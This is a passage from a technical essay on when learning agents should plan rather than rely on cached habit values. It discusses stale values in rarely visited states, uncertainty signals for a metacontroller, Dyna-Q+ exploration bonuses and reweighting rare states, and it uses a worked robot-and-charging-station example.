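Both models can fail when a well-learned value goes stale. Keramati and colleagues trained a simulated rat for either 40 or 240 trials before making the food unpleasant. After 40 trials, the rat was still planning and adjusted at once. After 240, it kept pressing the lever. It had stopped planning more than a hundred trials earlier, because its two stored values were far enough apart and certain enough. In the model by Daw and colleagues, the planner has already taken in the change, but the caching learner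 still wins control because its variance does not rise when the food is spoiled. In both cases, the arbitration rule works as designed and still produces a joint failure in the state the animal knows best.

The simulated rat eventually started planning again. No food arrived during the test, so its average reward fell and it gave up less by spending time on planning. The two stored values also drifted closer together. Such changes help little in a rarely visited state. One wasted detour a year hardly changes the robot's average reward, so stopping to check still means giving up about as much reward as before.

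New information also doesn't help if it reaches only the planner. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, the decision to plan depends entirely on what the caching learner has stored. Telling the planner that the station has shut would leave that decision unchanged, so the robot would turn off as usual even though planning could have given the right answer. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes override a habit when told of a change, and that their model does not explain how. Their planner also looks only three steps ahead and then relies on cached values, so it can still use an outdated value, as KataGo's searches did.

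The two models disagree about whether a wide gap between the stored values of two options should discourage thinking. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, a wide gap leads to habit after long training, even if both options remain available, but in the model by Daw and colleagues the gap makes no difference. No experiment had tested this when Keramati and colleagues wrote. If they are right, a stale value is less likely to be checked when it is far above the alternative. With a gap of 3 points, the robot needs a standard deviation of 2.8 before it checks, compared with 1.4 for a gap of 1 point.

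Agents can allow for staleness if they expect the world to change. Both models do this to some extent by letting old observations lose influence, so uncertainty never falls to zero, however long the training. For rare states, it matters whether observations lose weight with each visit or with time. If an old result loses weight only when a new one arrives, a robot that last saw a junction a year ago trusts its record as much as it did that day, whereas it would trust the record less if results lost weight with time.

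Keramati and colleagues treat each value as a random walk, which drifts by a small random amount at every step, so a value becomes less certain the longer the agent leaves it alone. In the robot's case, a closure takes 10 points off the detour and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step, which adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the variance per step. The standard deviation reaches 2.8, the level that triggers a check, after about 780 steps. The check should happen after about 290 steps, when the chance of a closure passes the break-even figure of 1 in 35. The random walk triggers it too late because it spreads the risk over many small drifts, while a real closure is a single large drop. Both rules would still have the robot check at a junction that it last saw 100,000 steps ago.

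An agent with a clock for each state and a fair idea of how fast the world changes can break the link for stale values too, without any experience of the rare state.

### When the uncertainty is itself a learned output

The simulated rat in the study by Keramati and colleagues kept its values in a table, with one entry for each action in each of a few states. An entry without data keeps the wide distribution it started with. An agent that uses one network for many states has no separate entries, so it has to compute its uncertainty from parameters shared across states.

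Suppose the robot estimates the value of driving on from one feature that all its junctions share, and it has driven on 1,000 times at busy ones. The standard deviation of the shared value is 5/√1,000, or 0.16 points. When the robot arrives at a lane it has never seen, it computes the same 0.16 and acts without checking. A table with a separate value for each junction would have kept the lane at its starting uncertainty. If that were 5 points, checking would be worth 0.84 points, more than four times the points the robot loses by checking.

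The robot's confidence is justified only if the lane is like the busy junctions in every way that matters. If the shared feature leaves out a difference that matters, the calculation will not reveal it. Learned uncertainty can still help, since the networks that Kang and colleagues trained to predict their own uncertainty gave higher values for more unusual images. It helps less when a rare state looks ordinary, as KataGo's lost positions did while its value output put its chance of winning above 99 per cent.

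### A metacontroller that cannot see the state

*When to Plan* describes an experiment built around this problem. The agent had a fast policy, which picks an action in one pass through a neural network, and a slower planner. A metacontroller learned by trial and error which to use. The researchers withheld the raw state from the metacontroller because reading it directly would have made the metacontroller as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs as the fast policy it was meant to supervise.

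The metacontroller received the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a score for how unsure the fast policy was, along with these values from the last few decisions. The fast policy consisted of four networks trained on the same examples. For continuous actions, such as movements of a robot arm, the score was the variance among the four networks' proposed actions. The networks tend to agree where the training examples determine the answer, but there is no particular reason to expect agreement elsewhere.

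Where the agent chose from a fixed set of moves, the researchers averaged the four networks' probabilities and measured the entropy of the average, which is highest when all moves look equally likely. This entropy can be high even when the networks agree. If two networks are sure of "left" and two are sure of "right", the average is 50/50 and the entropy is 0.69. If all four agree that left and right are equally good, the entropy is also 0.69, though there is nothing to gain by planning.

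The five tasks were pushing boxes onto targets, fetching a key to unlock a door, moving a robot arm around obstacles, solving mazes and steering to a location. Each had 20 layouts. The fast policy had learned to imitate the planner on half of the layouts and had no training on the other half. Every action took one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead took another k/2 units, so planning and carrying out ten steps took 15 units. The agent's return was the negative of the total time it took.

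The researchers then retrained the metacontroller with one signal missing at a time. The last column gives the best result from always using the fast policy or always planning to one fixed depth.

| Task | All signals | Without uncertainty | Without history | Best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | −24.3 | −73.9 | −110.7 | −44.7 |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −27.9 | −26.1 | −27.2 |
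| Robot arm | −12.2 | −16.1 | −21.1 | −30.0 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −25.0 | −19.1 | −24.5 |
| Steering | −39.6 | −41.2 | −40.7 | −41.2 |
| Average | −24.1 | −36.8 | −43.5 | −33.5 |

With all its signals, the metacontroller beat every fixed strategy on every task. Without the uncertainty score, it beat the best fixed strategy only on the robot arm task. This is good evidence that a signal about the fast policy's competence helps a metacontroller decide when to plan.

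Most of both drops comes from box pushing, so the effect is less general than the averages suggest. With that task excluded, the average falls from −24.1 to −27.6 without uncertainty and to −26.8 without history. Box pushing is the only task where a mistake can be irreversible, since a box in the wrong corner stays there. The researchers suggest that in three of the other tasks, the metacontroller could partly make up for the missing score by detecting that it was getting no closer to the goal. The robot at the junction gets no such warning, because the detour looks normal until the robot reaches the locked gate.

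The experiment did not test rare states. Half of the layouts were unfamiliar to the fast policy, so the metacontroller had as much practice with unfamiliar layouts as with familiar ones. If only one layout in 1,000 had been unfamiliar, it would have had 1/500 as much practice with unfamiliar layouts. *When to Plan* also reports no layouts held back from the metacontroller for a final test. The scores therefore seem to come from layouts it had trained on, and don't show how it would behave in a kind of situation that was new to both it and the fast policy.

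The researchers varied the share of familiar layouts, and the metacontroller used the fast policy more as that share rose. When every layout was familiar, it used only the fast policy. That was the right choice in those tasks, but a metacontroller trained only on tasks where planning wastes time has no chance to learn what a high uncertainty score means.

A single score makes that lesson easier to learn. Suppose the robot's town has 10,000 quiet junctions, each with one visit in 100,000. No junction supplies enough data for its own deliberation estimate, but together they make up a tenth of all visits. If the robot's score is high at all of them, the metacontroller can learn once to plan when the score is high, and then do so at a junction it has never seen. This seems to me the most promising feature of the design, though it works only if the score is high in the states that need planning.

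The networks' disagreement score would not detect stale values. The planner had a perfect model of each task, and the layouts did not change while it planned, so the fast policy's knowledge never went out of date. If the charging station shut, four networks trained on the same successful trips would all still recommend the detour to it, and the score would be low. The researchers leave open whether the metacontroller could keep track of a fast policy that was getting worse.

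They did show that the metacontroller can adapt as the fast policy improves. In three of the tasks, they saved the planner's moves and trained the fast policy on them while the metacontroller learned. Since the metacontroller called the planner mostly where the fast policy was unsure, the new training examples came mostly from the states that most needed them. The uncertainty scores fell, and the agent ended up using the fast policy alone. Saving the planner's results in this way repairs undertrained values without extra planning. But the metacontroller eventually receives almost only low scores. Dasgupta's small network learned to ignore a proportion that never varied, and nobody has tested whether this metacontroller would still respond if a high score appeared after a long absence.

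### What it costs to keep checking

If an agent's uncertainty estimates are unreliable, it can ignore them when deciding whether to recheck its cached values. The simplest method is to recheck on a random 1 per cent of visits. For a state that comes up every 100,000 steps, that means one check every ten million steps on average. If stations open or shut once in 10,000 steps, there will be about 1,000 changes between checks, and the robot will use its cached values without rechecking them on 99 visits out of 100.

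The table compares random checks with the alternatives, using the figures from the worked example.

| Policy | Points lost to checking, per visit | Points saved, per visit | Average steps between checks in a state seen every 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on every visit | 0.2 | 0.018 | 100,000 |
| Check on a random 1% of visits | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 10 million |
| Check on every visit to a rare state | 0.002 | 0.017 | 100,000 |

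Random checks lose about ten times as much as they save directly. They could still be worthwhile for their data, since nothing else provides evidence about deliberation once it has been estimated as not worth doing. But most of that data comes from common states. Checking only in rare states loses the same amount and saves almost a hundred times as much as checking at random.

The agent has to tell which states are rare, and one way is to track elapsed time. Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ algorithm does this. It extends his Dyna method, which uses replay to retrain cached values. During retraining, Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for each action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. An action therefore becomes more attractive the longer it goes untried.

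The bonus solves this problem by making the robot eventually retry the reopened station it had given up on. Its stored value for the detour was 4.56, against 5 for driving on. If κ is 0.01 and the robot drives on there every 100 steps, the bonus for driving on is only 0.1, and the detour overtakes it after about 2,900 steps. If the stored value for the detour had fallen to −2, that would take about 500,000 steps. The bonus therefore sensibly makes the robot test close alternatives more often than ones that look much worse.

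But the bonus makes an agent try an action rather than think about it, which works poorly at a rarely visited junction. If the robot has not been there for 100,000 steps, every action has a bonus of at least 3.2 points, including the detour to the locked gate. The robot would do better to use the clock to decide when to consult the list. Under the break-even rule, it would check whenever it had gone more than 290 steps without seeing whether the station was open. It would never check on a detour that it takes every 100 steps, but would always check on one that it takes every 100,000. A learned deliberation estimate performs worst on the rarely taken detour, while the clock works there without any training.

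Rechecking values after a fixed number of steps has two weaknesses. First, the robot must recognise where it is. If its camera confuses a quiet lane with a busy junction, the lane's clock will appear to have been reset that morning. Second, the rule assumes that all values change at the same rate. If a value depends on something that changes slowly, such as the course of a river, a check after 100,000 steps is nearly always wasted.

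An agent can also recheck states without waiting to visit them. If the robot reviews 20 of its 1,000 junctions each night, starting with those it reviewed least recently, it covers every junction once every 50 nights, however rarely it visits them. Reviewing them all equally is wasteful, since the robot will need some of the results only years later, but this matters little if it would otherwise be idle. As with replay, the review is useful only if it brings in new information. That is easy for charging stations, because one copy of the depot's list covers every junction, but an agent whose values depend on many unrelated facts has no such list.

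People may do some of this offline work. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment that separated learning from the final choices. People chose as though a planning system had already retrained their cached values during an earlier phase. Here the two systems cooperated instead of competing for control. This helps in a rare state because the agent does not need to realise, on arrival, that it ought to think.

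### Giving rare states more weight in training

A designer could instead make the rare states count for more during training, either by weighting their errors more heavily or by showing them to the agent more often. Training on state frequencies other than the agent's own can cause instability, among other difficulties.

Extra weight on a rare state can't help a network that lacks the capacity to tell the states apart. When the robot used one stored value for detours at both the main junction and the back lane, the best compromise was 7.94, and the robot wrongly turned off at the lane. With ten times the weight on the lane, the compromise falls to 7.45, and the robot still turns off. It changes its choice only when the value drops below 5, which takes more than 99 times the weight. It then drives past the station at the main junction too, losing 3 points on 99 visits in 100 to gain 3 on the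 other. Getting both choices right requires separate values for the two junctions.

Giving rare trips extra weight also adds no new information. If the robot has made 1,000 trips, ten of them to rare junctions, it could count each rare trip 99 times so that the two groups have equal total weight. An average over the reweighted trips is then about as noisy as an average over 40 ordinary ones, because it depends so heavily on the same ten results. If the station happened to be open on all ten, repeating them makes the robot more certain that it will be open next time. If the cached value is out of date, oversampling the old trips reinforces it.

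New examples would be better than repeated ones. In a simulator, a designer could close stations at random on quiet lanes so that the metacontroller learns the value of checking there, much as *When to Plan* did by making half its layouts unfamiliar. The metacontroller might then check too readily outside the simulator, where closures are less common. People who practised on bursts of displays with common targets similarly raised more false alarms. The designer can correct for this by scaling the results to the true frequencies, if those are known.

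All of these methods require someone to know which states are rare and what might go wrong in them. Counting visits is enough when the states can be listed. When they are camera images or Go positions, nearly every one is new, and the designer has to decide which differences matter. Wu could add ring positions to KataGo's training because attackers had already shown that rings were the problem, but he had no such warning of the weaknesses that later attackers found.
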